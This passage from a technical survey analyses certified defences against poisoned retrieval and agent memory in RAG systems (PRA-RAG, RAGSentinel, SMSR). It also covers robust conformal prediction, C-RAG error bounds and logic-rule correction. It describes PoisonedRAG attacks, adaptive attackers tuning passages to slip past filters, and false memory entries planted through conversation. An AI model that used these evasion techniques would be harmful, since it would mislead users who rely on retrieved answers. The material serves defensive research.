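By default, PRA-RAG retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It joins the three embeddings in each group into one vector and measures the distance between two groups by the angle between their vectors. For each group, it finds the smallest angle that includes more than half of all groups, then chooses the group for which this angle is smallest. The language model receives a weighted average of that group's three embeddings instead of their text.

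A single malicious passage appears in 21 of the 56 groups, which leaves a clean majority of 35. With two malicious passages, 36 groups contain at least one of them, so the default setting tolerates only one. For k passages, k′ of them malicious, and groups of n, a clean majority requires C(k − k′, n) > C(k, n)/2.

Tan and colleagues' theorem limits how far such an attack can move the chosen group. Let z be the choice for the clean passages, and let R be an angle such that more than half of the groups remain within R of z after any allowed corruption. Let z′ be the choice after the attack. Since z′ has the smallest majority radius, more than half of the groups also lie within R of z′. Two majorities must share at least one group, so the angle between z and z′ is at most 2R. The practical algorithm only approximates the best centre, which raises the limit to 3R.

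This bound holds whatever the malicious passages contain, but it limits the angle between embeddings, not the change in the answer. The certified limits under attack range from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or 48 to 134 degrees. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so the larger limits rule out very little. The bound also applies to the joined list of embeddings, whereas the model receives their weighted average. No theorem connects the angle to what the model writes. For example, replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" may barely move a passage's embedding, even though it changes the answer.

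To show that the chosen group is clean, Tan and colleagues need the stronger assumption that most clean groups lie inside some ball and every group with a malicious passage lies outside it by a positive margin. In the main text they present the method as needing no such separation, but they add the requirement in the appendix, where they concede that no geometric method can guarantee a clean choice without a margin.

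Some of the reported limits are not certificates even for the embedding. When there are more than 200 groups, PRA-RAG uses a random sample of 200. Tan and colleagues prove that the sampled radius is probably no larger than the true one, but a valid upper limit must be at least as large as the true radius. They also report limits for 20 passages, four of them malicious, where fewer than half of the groups of three are clean (560 of 1,140).

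With Mistral-7B and one malicious passage among eight, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded against PRA-RAG on 1% of Natural Questions, 1% of MS-MARCO and 3% of HotpotQA, compared with 9%, 12% and 24% against RobustRAG. But RobustRAG answered more questions correctly under attack, especially on HotpotQA (56% against 37%). When PRA-RAG gave the model the chosen passages as text, attack success rose to 9%, 4% and 11%, so averaging provides much of the protection. PRA-RAG took about six seconds per question.

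### RAGSentinel: outliers in hidden states

RAGSentinel measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate, openly available encoder. It runs the encoder on the question alone and then on the question with each passage, and the difference between the two internal states is the passage's shift. RAGSentinel keeps the entries that change most, shortens unusually long shifts, and subtracts the average shift to remove what all the passages have in common. What remains of each shift is its residual.

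RAGSentinel then finds the geometric median of the residuals, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of outliers cannot move this point arbitrarily far. RAGSentinel scores each passage based on its angle to the median and to its nearest neighbours, discards passages with high scores, and gives the language model at most half of the original list, rounded up.

Quan and colleagues prove that this final set has the full size and contains only benign passages, under three assumptions:

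- Fewer than half of the retrieved passages are malicious.
- The benign residuals point in similar directions, lie within a distance Δ of each other, and have an average of length at least r₀.
- Every malicious residual has a cosine distance of at least γ from every benign one. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle, so it is 0 for the same direction and 2 for opposite directions.

The theorem also needs three inequalities. First, r₀ must exceed Δk/(k − 2k′). Second, γ must exceed the largest cosine distance between two benign residuals. Third, a lower bound on the gap between malicious and benign scores must exceed D/(1 + σ), where D is an upper bound on the benign scores and σ measures the relative spread of all the scores.

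The separation assumption excludes the attacks that would defeat the filter. An adversary would try to write a passage whose residual points in nearly the same direction as that of a benign passage. If the adversary succeeded, the cosine distance between the two residuals would be close to 0, the assumption would fail, and the theorem would no longer apply. Whether the guarantee holds therefore depends on the malicious text, which a defender cannot know in advance.

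The first inequality is more demanding than it looks. Subtracting the average shift makes the residuals add up to zero, so the benign average can be long only if the malicious residuals pull strongly the other way. The average malicious shift must therefore lie more than

k²/(k′(k − 2k′))

times as far from the average benign shift as the two most different benign shifts lie from each other. For one malicious passage among ten, this factor is 12.5, and it is never below 8.

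Quan and colleagues do not report how often these conditions hold, but one of their own examples violates them. The question in that example is when people can withdraw money from a retirement account. A benign list of questions without answers scored 1.95, while a malicious passage scored 1.84. Under the theorem's conditions, every benign score would be below every malicious one. The filter still removed both malicious passages, along with the benign list. Some scores in the examples exceed 2, the maximum under the printed formula, so the program may not match it.

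Quan and colleagues defend the separation assumption as a description of when the filter should work, not a claim that every false passage meets it. They also argue that an attacker without access to the encoder cannot reword a false claim to erase the trace it leaves there. They acknowledge that defending against an attacker who can query the encoder remains an open problem. The encoder is a public model, so it stays secret only if the attacker does not guess which one the defender chose.

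The adaptive tests assume an attacker who knows every step of the filter. For each question, the attacker generates 50 PoisonedRAG passages and simulates the filter to choose among them. One version of the attack picks the passage closest to the benign consensus, another picks the passage with the longest shift that the filter won't shorten, and a third picks the passage that least affects the numbers the filter examines. With Mistral-7B, these attacks succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions, compared with 4% to 9% for ordinary PoisonedRAG. RobustRAG did better on MS-MARCO, where attacks succeeded on 3% to 4% of questions.

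The simulated filter used the same encoder as the default defence, which favoured the attacker. But choosing among 50 finished passages is a weak search. An attacker could instead revise one passage many times to bring its residual closer to those of benign passages.

With the filter in place, average attack success across the three question sets rose from 6% when one of the ten passages was malicious to 36% when four were. Four of ten is still a minority, so the assumption that most passages are benign held, and the failures must come from the other conditions.

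With one malicious passage, attack success ranged from 3% to 11% across three language models, three question sets and three standard attacks. The loss in clean accuracy depended on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, clean accuracy fell from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA, but with Mistral-7B on MS-MARCO it did not fall.

### SMSR: an agent's growing memory

Some AI agents save notes from their conversations and retrieve them later, sometimes for other users. An attacker can then plant a false entry just by talking to the agent. Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval (SMSR) has two defences against this.

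The first checks where an entry came from, not what it says. A trusted server gives each new entry a code computed from the entry's content and a secret key, and the agent ignores entries without a valid code. An intruder who can write to the database but lacks the key has almost no chance of forging a valid code. In Sharma's tests, this cut the success rate of unsigned entries from 93–100% to zero. It does not stop an attack by a legitimate user, because the agent signs whatever it saves from that user's conversation.

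For that case, SMSR retrieves 20 signed entries and draws five random samples of five entries each. The model answers from each sample, and a language-model judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. SMSR returns the first answer with the most common label.

If one of the 20 entries is malicious, it has a 25% chance of appearing in a given sample and a 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three of the five samples. The latter is Sharma's bound on the chance of a malicious majority, which rises to 40% with two malicious entries and 68% with three. The calculation holds whatever the entries contain, but someone must limit how many an attacker can add.

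The step from samples to answers depends on the judge. If the judge mistakes the attacker's answer for a correct one and labels all five answers correct, SMSR returns the first answer, which has a 25% chance of coming from a sample with the malicious entry. Sharma's test questions concern the policies of an invented company, so a judge could recognise a false policy only if it had information about the right answer or the attacker's, and a deployed system normally has neither. A judge that could recognise every malicious answer would make the vote unnecessary, because the system could reject those answers.

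The proof also has a smaller gap because it assumes that a malicious answer needs at least three of the five votes to win. With three labels, two malicious votes can tie with two correct ones, and the algorithm has no stated rule for ties. With seven samples, three malicious votes can beat two correct and two neutral ones. Sharma gives a bound of 7.1% for seven samples, but the probability that at least three contain the malicious entry is 24%. Requiring an outright majority would close this gap.

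In 450 trials with one malicious entry among about 20, attacks against SMSR succeeded 8.0% of the time. A simpler consistency check with no guarantee did slightly better, at 3.8%. When the attacker planted the entry through conversation, SMSR lowered attack success from 65.3% to 5.3%. SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

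### What each method assumes, proves and measures

The measured results come from different attacks and test sets, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Limit on the amount of poison | Assumption about its content | What the theorem proves | Measured under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG | At most a fifth of passages, or under half with a perfect detector | Its answers contradict benign ones, and detector errors are rare and independent | Malicious passages probably stay out of long lists | 60% to 65% accuracy, against 66% clean (GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions) |
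| RAGPart | Few poisoned parts per document | Its effect shrinks when embeddings are averaged | Averaging suppresses poison better than joining text | Fewer malicious documents retrieved |
| RAGMask | None | It depends on a few influential tokens | No certificate | Fewer malicious documents retrieved |
| PRA-RAG | Fewer than half of all groups contain any | None for the bound, but separation for a clean choice | A limit on how far the chosen embedding moves | 1% to 3% attack success (Mistral-7B, PoisonedRAG) |
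| RAGSentinel | Under half of passages | Each malicious passage is far from every benign one in the encoder | The model receives only benign passages | 3% to 11% attack success |
| SMSR, second defence | A fixed number among the retrieved entries | The judge recognises every malicious answer | A limit on the chance of a malicious majority (10.4% for one entry in 20) | 8.0% attack success |

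## Guarantees averaged over a population

A method that certifies a single input has to consider the worst change an adversary could make to that input. If a developer only needs a low error rate across many inputs, a few hundred held-out examples are often enough. The best-known tool for this second task is conformal prediction, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any classifier, although a poor one produces large sets.

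### Split conformal prediction

Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders proved the basic theorem in 1999. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain its most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The developer sets aside n labeled examples that the classifier never saw in training. Each gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label, so a high score means a bad mistake. For a coverage of 1 − α, the developer sorts the scores and takes the one in position

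⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold q, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The prediction set for a new input contains every label with a score of at most q.

Suppose the target is 80% and nine held-out images have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.70, and the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the classifier gives a new image 50% for "cat", 32% for "dog" and 18% for "fox", the set is {cat, dog}. If it gives "cat" 95%, the set is {cat}.

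The proof relies on exchangeability: every ordering of the ten images (the nine held-out ones and the new one) is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The score of the new image's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10, assuming no ties. The set contains the true label exactly when that rank is 8 or lower, which happens with probability 80%. For other values of n and α, the coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

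The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy. Even random scores would give the right coverage, but the sets would be large and useless. The number of held-out examples does limit the coverage target. With nine examples, a 99% target would require the tenth-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to contain every label. Avoiding this takes at least 99 examples.

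The 80% coverage is an average over possible held-out sets as well as new images. Once the developer has picked nine images, the coverage is fixed at some unknown value, and there is a 7% chance that it is below 60%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

As with any marginal guarantee, the failures may all fall on one group. A developer can calibrate separately for each group they know about, but in general no method whose prediction sets are small enough to be useful can guarantee the rate for every individual.

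### How an attack breaks exchangeability

An adversary alters the new image after the developer has calibrated on clean ones. Lowering the probability of "cat" from 50% to 25% raises its score from 0.50 to 0.75, which is above the threshold, so the true label drops out of the set. Scores on attacked images tend to rank near the top, so the ten ranks are no longer equally likely and the proof no longer applies. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 90% coverage target, and coverage fell to about 30%.

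Some conformal methods allow for a change in the data if the developer can estimate it. Gendler and colleagues argue that an attack can cause a large, arbitrary change that is extremely hard to estimate, so they limit the size of the perturbation instead. Their method, Randomly Smoothed Conformal Prediction (RSCP), averages the score S of each label y over noisy copies of the image:

S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of S(x + v, y) over Gaussian noise v).

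The bound behind randomized smoothing implies that a perturbation with an L2 length of at most ε can raise the score S̃ by at most ε/σ, where σ is the noise level. RSCP therefore adds ε/σ to the threshold. If the true label's score on the clean image is below the old threshold, its score on the altered image must be below the new one. The clean score is below the old threshold with probability at least 1 − α, so the prediction set contains the true label with at least that probability under any attack of length at most ε.

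This makes the sets larger. Suppose the scores in the example are averages over noisy copies, with σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.125. The threshold rises by 0.5 on the transformed scale, which moves it from 0.70 to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.70) + 0.5), or about 0.85, on the original scale. The set now includes any label with a probability of at least about 15%, which adds "fox" to "cat" and "dog".

### The sampling error and its repair

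RSCP's proof uses the exact average over all possible noise, but a program can only estimate that average from a limited number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues left bounding the estimation error to future work. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the guarantee is invalid in practice without such a bound.

The threshold depends on all the held-out examples, so bounding the error separately for each one would not work well. If 10,000 independent bounds each hold with 99.9% probability, the chance that they all hold is 0.0045%.

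Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by using the finite average itself as the score. Every image gets the same number of fresh noisy copies, so the scores are still exchangeable and the held-out examples need no error bounds. The new image needs two error bounds, one for its clean version and one for its altered version. If each bound fails with probability β, calibrating for coverage of 1 − α + 2β compensates for both possible failures.

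With N noisy copies, each bound allows for an error of b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). A label enters the set if its average score is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ) + b.

For N = 256 and β = 0.001, b is about 0.116. Even if q stays at 0.70, this limit is 1.035. No score can exceed 1, so the set contains every label.

The same thing happened in the experiments, where the repaired method, RSCP+, returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) attributes such results to both raising the threshold and lowering the score of each new image.

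To get useful sets, Yan and colleagues reshaped the scores before averaging. They replaced each score with its rank among another 500 held-out examples, then applied a steep S-shaped curve. For a 90% target, the curve moves ranks below about 89% close to 0 and ranks above about 91% close to 1. Few scores remain near the threshold, so raising it adds fewer labels than it would with the original scores. If the new threshold is 0.5, for example, the limit in the formula is about 0.90 instead of more than 1.

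On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average set from 10 labels to 2.3 for an L2 budget of 0.125, which is enough to change one colour value by 32 brightness steps. With 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256, the average was 1.8. On CIFAR-100, reshaping and extra training together reduced the average to 18 labels. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.25 and a tighter error bound, the average was 59.

### One noisy copy per image

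In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) make a single noisy copy of each held-out image and each new image, then run ordinary conformal prediction with a higher coverage target. They don't estimate an average score.

For a new image, let p be the probability, over its own noise, that the set contains the true label. The smoothing bound applies to this probability too, so an attack of length r can lower it to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The value of p is unknown and differs between images, but the bound is a convex function of p, so its average over images is at least its value at the average p. One correction therefore works for the whole population. To keep 90% coverage with r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the developer calibrates for 96.3%.

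The resulting sets are about as small as those of an earlier method that needs 70 to 110 noisy copies per input. The guarantee is slightly weaker than RSCP's, because it covers only average coverage, while RSCP also ensures that any label scoring below the original threshold on the clean image is in the set after an attack. The noise must be fresh for each query, because an adversary who knew it in advance could break the guarantee.

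### Proxy certificates

Conformal risk control extends the idea from missing labels to other losses between 0 and 1. The loss must never increase as the developer makes some setting λ stricter. The developer chooses the least strict λ for which

(total loss on the held-out examples + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new input is then at most α. The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on that input. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, this is the same as split conformal prediction.

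Zargarbashi and colleagues later used this method to calibrate a proxy certificate, a substitute for randomized smoothing that needs less computation. An image passes the proxy if the network's confidence in the label on one noisy copy reaches a threshold λ. To calibrate λ, they ran the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabeled images and counted a loss whenever an image passed the proxy but failed the full certificate. Because the full certificate is sound, an attack can change the label only on images that fail it. The count can therefore overstate the number of vulnerable images that pass the proxy, but it can't understate it.

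An adversary may also alter an image to make the proxy more likely to approve it. To allow for this, the limit falls from α to Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the limit is 2.7%, so the proxy may wrongly approve at most 12 of 500 held-out images. At r = 0.5, it may wrongly approve only one. At r = 0.75, the limit is 0.08%, but with 500 images the added 1 alone contributes 0.2%, so the proxy has to reject everything. Calibrating the proxy for that radius would take at least 1,200 images.

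The table gives results in percent for a 50-layer network on ImageNet. "Correct" means the method certified or approved the image and the label was right.

| Radius | Certified by smoothing | Certified and correct | Approved by proxy | Approved and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06 | 56.08 | 56.11 | 48.53 |
| 0.25 | 64.91 | 53.61 | 46.29 | 41.70 |
| 0.5 | 54.65 | 47.62 | 29.01 | 28.04 |
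| 0.75 | 45.54 | 41.12 | – | – |

The proxy reduces the decision to certify from 1,950 runs to one, but the system still needs a vote over 50 noisy copies to choose the label. The total therefore falls from 2,000 runs to 51, about 39 times fewer. The system can also fall back on the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At radius 0.14, this takes 829 runs on average and approves 72% of images, slightly more than smoothing alone approves, because the 72% includes the proxy's false approvals.

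More computation during calibration recovers some of the lost approvals. With a vision transformer at radius 0.5, the proxy approved 37.5% of images. This rose to 49.8% when Zargarbashi and colleagues used 20,000 noisy copies of each held-out image to estimate that image's worst case. With this calibration, the proxy could also approve 38.9% at radius 0.75, where smoothing certified 59.8%. On a news classifier with the standard calibration, the proxy approved 70.7% of texts against one inserted token, compared with 89.3% for the full certificate. Against three inserted tokens, the proxy approved 23.9%, compared with 61.8% for the full certificate.

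The 5% limit is on false approvals as a share of all images, not of approved images. If the proxy approves 29% of images and false approvals reach the limit, about one approval in six is false. In the ImageNet test at radius 0.5, the measured false-approval rate was only 0.26% of all images.

The guarantee also assumes that the clean images come from the same population as the held-out ones. An attacker who can choose which images to submit could look for one that the proxy wrongly approves, then submit it repeatedly. A per-input certificate would still hold against this attacker, apart from its small sampling error. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy for tasks that tolerate a small error rate, such as auditing large data sets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

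### C-RAG: a bound on average error

A RAG system writes free text, so it has no short list of labels from which to build a prediction set, but a developer can still bound its average error. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this with a stated confidence. At 90% confidence, the bound is true for at least nine in ten possible held-out samples. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the expected loss is low when averaged over all such samples.

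*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to retrieval. The system retrieves solved examples of a task for the language model to imitate, and each answer gets an error between 0 and 1. In the experiments, the error is 1 minus ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference text. If the system writes several candidate answers, only the best one's error counts, although a user would not know which one that is.

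Let R̂ be the average error on n held-out cases, and let δ be the allowed probability that the bound is wrong. The bound is the smaller of two numbers. One is the value b above R̂ for which

R̂ ln(R̂/b) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ)/n.

The other is the value b for which

e · P(Bin(n, b) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) = δ,

where Bin(n, b) is the number of failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability b, and e is about 2.718.

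For an average error of 0.3 on 1,000 cases and 90% confidence, the two values are 0.332 and 0.327, so the bound is about 0.33. With 100 cases it would be about 0.39.

C-RAG can also search for settings, such as the number of examples to retrieve, that keep the average error below a target. Testing many settings raises the chance that one passes by luck, so the method divides δ among them. With 20 settings and 1,000 cases, a simplified version of the bound requires the measured error to be at least 0.051 below the target, compared with 0.034 for a single setting.

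### The bound does not cover each answer

Kang and colleagues print the guarantee as

P[R(T(x), y) ≤ α̂] ≥ 1 − δ,

where α̂ is the bound and R(T(x), y) is their notation for the error of the answer to one question x with reference text y. Read literally, this means that at least 90% of answers have an error of at most 0.33, which doesn't follow. Suppose 30% of answers are completely wrong, with an error of 1, and the rest are perfect. The average error is 0.3, but 30% of answers exceed the bound.

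The inequalities in the proof limit only the average error, and Bates and colleagues define risk as the expected loss. The proof therefore shows that, with 90% confidence in the held-out sample, the average error on future questions is at most 0.33. Under that bound alone, up to two-thirds of the answers could have an error of 0.5 or more. Kang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that some answers may have excessive errors.

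### When the questions change

The basic bound assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Kang and colleagues extend it to any distribution within a Hellinger distance ρ of the original. For two distributions that give each case the probabilities p and q, this distance is

H = √(1 − Σ√(pq)),

where the sum is over all cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no case in common.

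Let s be the standard deviation of the error on the held-out cases. Before allowances for sampling, the average error after the worst shift is at most

R̂ + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R̂) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) · s.

With R̂ = 0.3, s = 0.2 and ρ = 0.2, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.055 + 0.108, or about 0.46. With 1,000 cases and 90% confidence, the allowances for sampling raise the bound to about 0.63. The formula holds only up to a maximum ρ. The exponent in that maximum differs between the theorem and the lemma behind it, but ρ = 0.2 is within the limit under either version.

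The added terms correspond to two ways the questions can change. If 7.84% of the traffic consists of questions of an entirely new kind, the Hellinger distance is 0.2. If the system fails on all of these questions, the average error rises by 0.0784 × 0.7, which is the 0.055 term. The 0.108 term allows for a shift in the proportions of familiar questions towards the hard ones.

### What the experiments covered

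Kang and colleagues tested C-RAG with Llama-2-7B on four tasks: writing email subject lines (AESLC), writing sentences that use given words (CommonGen), and turning structured data into text (DART and E2E). The examples came from more than six million documents drawn from 30 public data sets. They compared four retrievers. BM25 matches words, while BGE, OpenAI's ada and a retriever trained on similar data compare embeddings.

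With 90% confidence, the bounds stayed above the average errors on randomly drawn test sets, in some cases by only about 0.001. Retrieving more examples lowered the bounds for every retriever, and the specially trained one usually had the lowest. To test distribution shifts, Kang and colleagues changed how often each test case appeared. The bounds held, rose roughly linearly with ρ, and remained informative up to ρ = 0.2. This did not test the system on new kinds of questions, which the theorem also covers.

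### The proof that retrieval helps

Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval probably lowers the bound, but for a much simpler model than the Llama-2-7B they tested. Their proof covers a transformer with a single attention layer, where each retrieved example is a single token, whereas Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and a real example contains many tokens.

The proof assumes that the retriever distinguishes examples with the right output from others better than chance, with limited variation. It also assumes that the transformer pays some minimum attention to examples with the same meaning as the question, and that its predictions without retrieval are better than random. With a very large collection of examples, the probability that retrieval lowers the bound is then at least

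1 − pₜ − 25/(16N),

where N is the number of retrieved examples and pₜ is a term that shrinks as the transformer improves and the held-out set grows. With N = 15, the last term is about 0.10, so the theorem can never promise more than about 90%. With N = 1, it promises nothing. The experiments are better evidence that retrieval helped Llama-2-7B on these four tasks.

### Why a shift limit is not a poison limit

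ρ measures a change in the questions and reference answers, so it does not account for poisoned documents. The theorem assumes that the rest of the system, including the document collection, stays fixed. An attacker who plants documents leaves ρ at 0 but may completely change the system's answers. An average error of 0.3 could rise to 1 with no change in the distribution of questions and reference answers.

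If the malicious documents were in the collection during calibration, the measured error would include their average effect. An attacker can avoid this by adding the documents after calibration. The proof that retrieval helps does not cover this case either, because a malicious example written to resemble the question violates the assumption about the retriever.

RobustRAG starts from a limit on the number of malicious passages and works out the worst answer to each question, which C-RAG does not do. To extend C-RAG's bound to poisoning, a defender would need to know what share of questions the malicious documents affect. If that share were at most 2%, the average error could rise by at most 0.02, and the defender could add this to the bound. The number of documents doesn't determine the share, since one document that matches a common question can affect a larger share of questions than a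 thousand that match rare ones.

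## Certifying predictions corrected by logical rules

A stop sign is a red octagon with the word "STOP" on it. One network can classify the sign while others detect its shape, color and text. If the first network reports a stop sign and another finds no octagon, at least one of them is wrong. Several research groups use such contradictions to correct a network's answer, then certify the corrected answer. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to conformal prediction, where it can keep prediction sets smaller under attack. In *COLEP*, the network that classifies the sign is called the main model, and the others are called knowledge models.

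### One rule and two detectors

A stop sign without an octagon is the only one of the four possible combinations that breaks the rule "stop sign implies octagon". The system multiplies the probability of that combination by e^(−w), where w is the rule's weight, and rescales all four probabilities to add up to 1. Kang and colleagues use w = 1.5, which makes the factor 0.223.

If the main model gives "stop sign" a probability of s and the octagon detector reports a probability of o, the corrected odds of a stop sign are

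s/(1 − s) × (o + (1 − o)e^(−w)).

Suppose an adversary alters a speed-limit sign so that the main model assigns "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, while the octagon detector correctly outputs 0. The rule lowers the odds of "stop sign" from 9 to about 2, and the probability from 0.9 to 0.67. A system that picks the likelier answer would still output "stop sign". The rule would need a weight above 2.2 to bring the probability below one half. In conformal prediction, the drop to 0.67 can be enough to remove "stop sign" from the prediction set, because a label is excluded as soon as its score crosses the threshold.

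If the same alteration also fools the octagon detector, then o = 1, the factor is 1, and the answer stays at 0.9. The rule helps only when at least one of the two detectors resists the attack.

A rule in this direction can only lower the probability of a stop sign. Kang and colleagues also use rules in the other direction, such as "the word STOP implies a stop sign", which can multiply the odds by up to 4.5.

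### Markov logic and its cost

A Markov logic network applies the same calculation to any number of weighted rules. It assigns a weight to every combination of true and false for the statements involved, so n statements give 2ⁿ combinations. Each weight depends on the detectors' probabilities and on the rules the combination satisfies. The corrected probability of a stop sign is the total weight of the combinations that include one, divided by the total weight of all combinations.

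In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made one of the first attempts to certify such a system. They used randomized smoothing to find a range for each detector's probability, then bounded the corrected probability over all values in those ranges.

They proved that the second step is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the total weights of the combinations where the answer is yes and no. If we multiply every "yes" weight by e^b, the probability of yes becomes

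e^b·Z₁/(Z₀ + e^b·Z₁).

As b grows, this traces an S-shaped curve that is steepest where b = ln(Z₀/Z₁). A program that could determine how far the answer moves under small changes could find the steepest point, and from it the ratio of Z₀ to Z₁. Computing that ratio is the original counting problem.

Yang and colleagues therefore assume that exact inference is feasible and look for a bound on the corrected probability. Its logarithm is ln Z₁ − ln(Z₀ + Z₁), so a simple upper bound subtracts the smallest possible second term from the largest possible first term. But these two extremes may occur at different values of the same detector's probability. To discourage that, they add λε to both terms, where ε is the change in a detector's probability and λ is an adjustable multiplier. The additions cancel when the two values agree, so the bound is valid for every λ, and a program can search for the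 λ that gives the tightest bound. For Bayesian networks shaped like binary trees, they give an efficient method that computes exact bounds.

### Tests on primates and stock prices

Yang and colleagues trained 25 networks to recognize 18 kinds of primate and seven larger groups, such as apes and monkeys. The rules specify which kinds belong to which groups and which categories exclude each other. For an L2 budget of 0.5 and noise of σ = 0.25, adding the rules raised certified accuracy from 20% to 76% when the adversary attacked 10% of the networks, and from 20% to 34% when it attacked half of them. The score counts yes-or-no answers, such as "gorilla or not", which are easier than naming one of 18 kinds.

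This threat model doesn't fit an ordinary altered photograph, because all 25 networks receive the same picture and a change to it reaches all of them. The image tests attack at most 50% of the networks. Attacking only 10% would make sense if, for example, the networks had separate cameras.

The rules also can't catch every error. If an attack makes a gorilla look like a siamang, which is not a great ape, the answer conflicts with the output of the network that recognizes great apes. Mistaking a gorilla for a chimpanzee causes no such conflict, because both are great apes.

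In a second test, the system extracted stock prices from news articles, and the rules required the prices on two days to match the reported gain or loss. Here the adversary attacked every detector by changing its confidence directly instead of editing the article. With changes of up to 0.9, the rules raised certified accuracy from 38% to 59%. Without the rules, certified accuracy is 99.7% for changes of up to 0.1, but clean accuracy is only 91.3%. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the two figures must measure different things.

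### CARE: smoothing the whole system

Exact inference soon becomes impossible as the number of statements grows. In *CARE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) built a system for AwA2, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. It uses 1,590 rules and 163 statements (50 animals, 85 attributes such as "furry" and 28 larger groups). Since each statement can be true or false, there are about 10⁴⁹ combinations.

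CARE replaces the exact calculation with variational inference, which approximates the original distribution with a simpler one. The simpler distribution treats the statements as independent, and a graph convolutional network computes their probabilities. The network passes information between statements that share a rule, so the computation grows with the number of these links rather than the number of combinations. Training uses the correct labels and alternates between fitting the network to the rules and adjusting the rule weights.

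Zhang and colleagues certify an answer by treating the detectors and the graph network together as the base classifier in randomized smoothing. Every detector therefore receives the same altered image, which fixes the problem with the threat model in the primate test. Because smoothing works with any base classifier, the certificate stays valid even if the graph network approximates the rules badly.

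The table shows certified accuracy in percent at the radii Zhang and colleagues highlight. For the malware files, the budget is the number of features the adversary may change.

| Task | Budget | Best method without rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (AwA2) | L2, 2.0 | 36.0 | 61.8 |
| Five-letter words (Word50) | L2, 0.5 | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | L2, 0.4 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
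| PDF malware | 7 features | 53.8 | 54.5 |

The gain is largest where the statements overlap most. Word50 has only 50 possible words, and any three letters are enough to identify each one, so the system can recover from two misread letters. On traffic signs, the methods without rules already do well.

For malware, Zhang and colleagues report an improvement from 22.6% to 54.5%, but the first figure comes from an ensemble of networks. A single network that they trained to predict the relevant file features along with the main label reached 53.8% without any rules, so most of the gain came from the extra training labels.

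On AwA2, the same kind of training without rules did no better than the other methods, so extra labels don't explain CARE's lead there. But CARE also uses many more networks, and its best clean accuracy is 96.6%, compared with 84.2% for the best method without rules, so some of the improvement comes from having a better classifier. CARE's results also depend on the number of attributes. It certified 49.0% of images at radius 2 with 50 attributes, but only 29.2% with ten randomly chosen ones, which is less than the best method without rules.

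### Probabilistic circuits

Kang and colleagues wanted to avoid both the exponential cost of Markov logic and the approximation error of variational inference. They used probabilistic circuits, which are graphs with three kinds of node. A leaf node holds the probability of a single statement, such as "octagon" or "no octagon". A product node multiplies its inputs, and a sum node takes a weighted sum of them. For the stop-sign rule, a small circuit can compute

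s × (o + 0.223(1 − o)) + (1 − s).

The first term covers the cases with a stop sign, and the second covers those without one. Dividing the first term by the total gives the corrected probability.

Such calculations are exact when the inputs to each product node concern different statements and the inputs to each sum node all concern the same ones. A single pass through the circuit then replaces adding up many combinations. If a stop sign implied ten separate attributes, the circuit could multiply ten factors like the one in parentheses instead of adding up 1,024 combinations.

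The time for a pass grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the circuit, which can be enormous. Kang and colleagues describe a construction with one product node for every combination of true and false values. For the 50 animals in AwA2 alone, that would take more than 10¹⁵ nodes. They report that COLEP takes 35.6 milliseconds per pass on AwA2, compared with 35.2 for a standard model, so their program must use a more compact construction.

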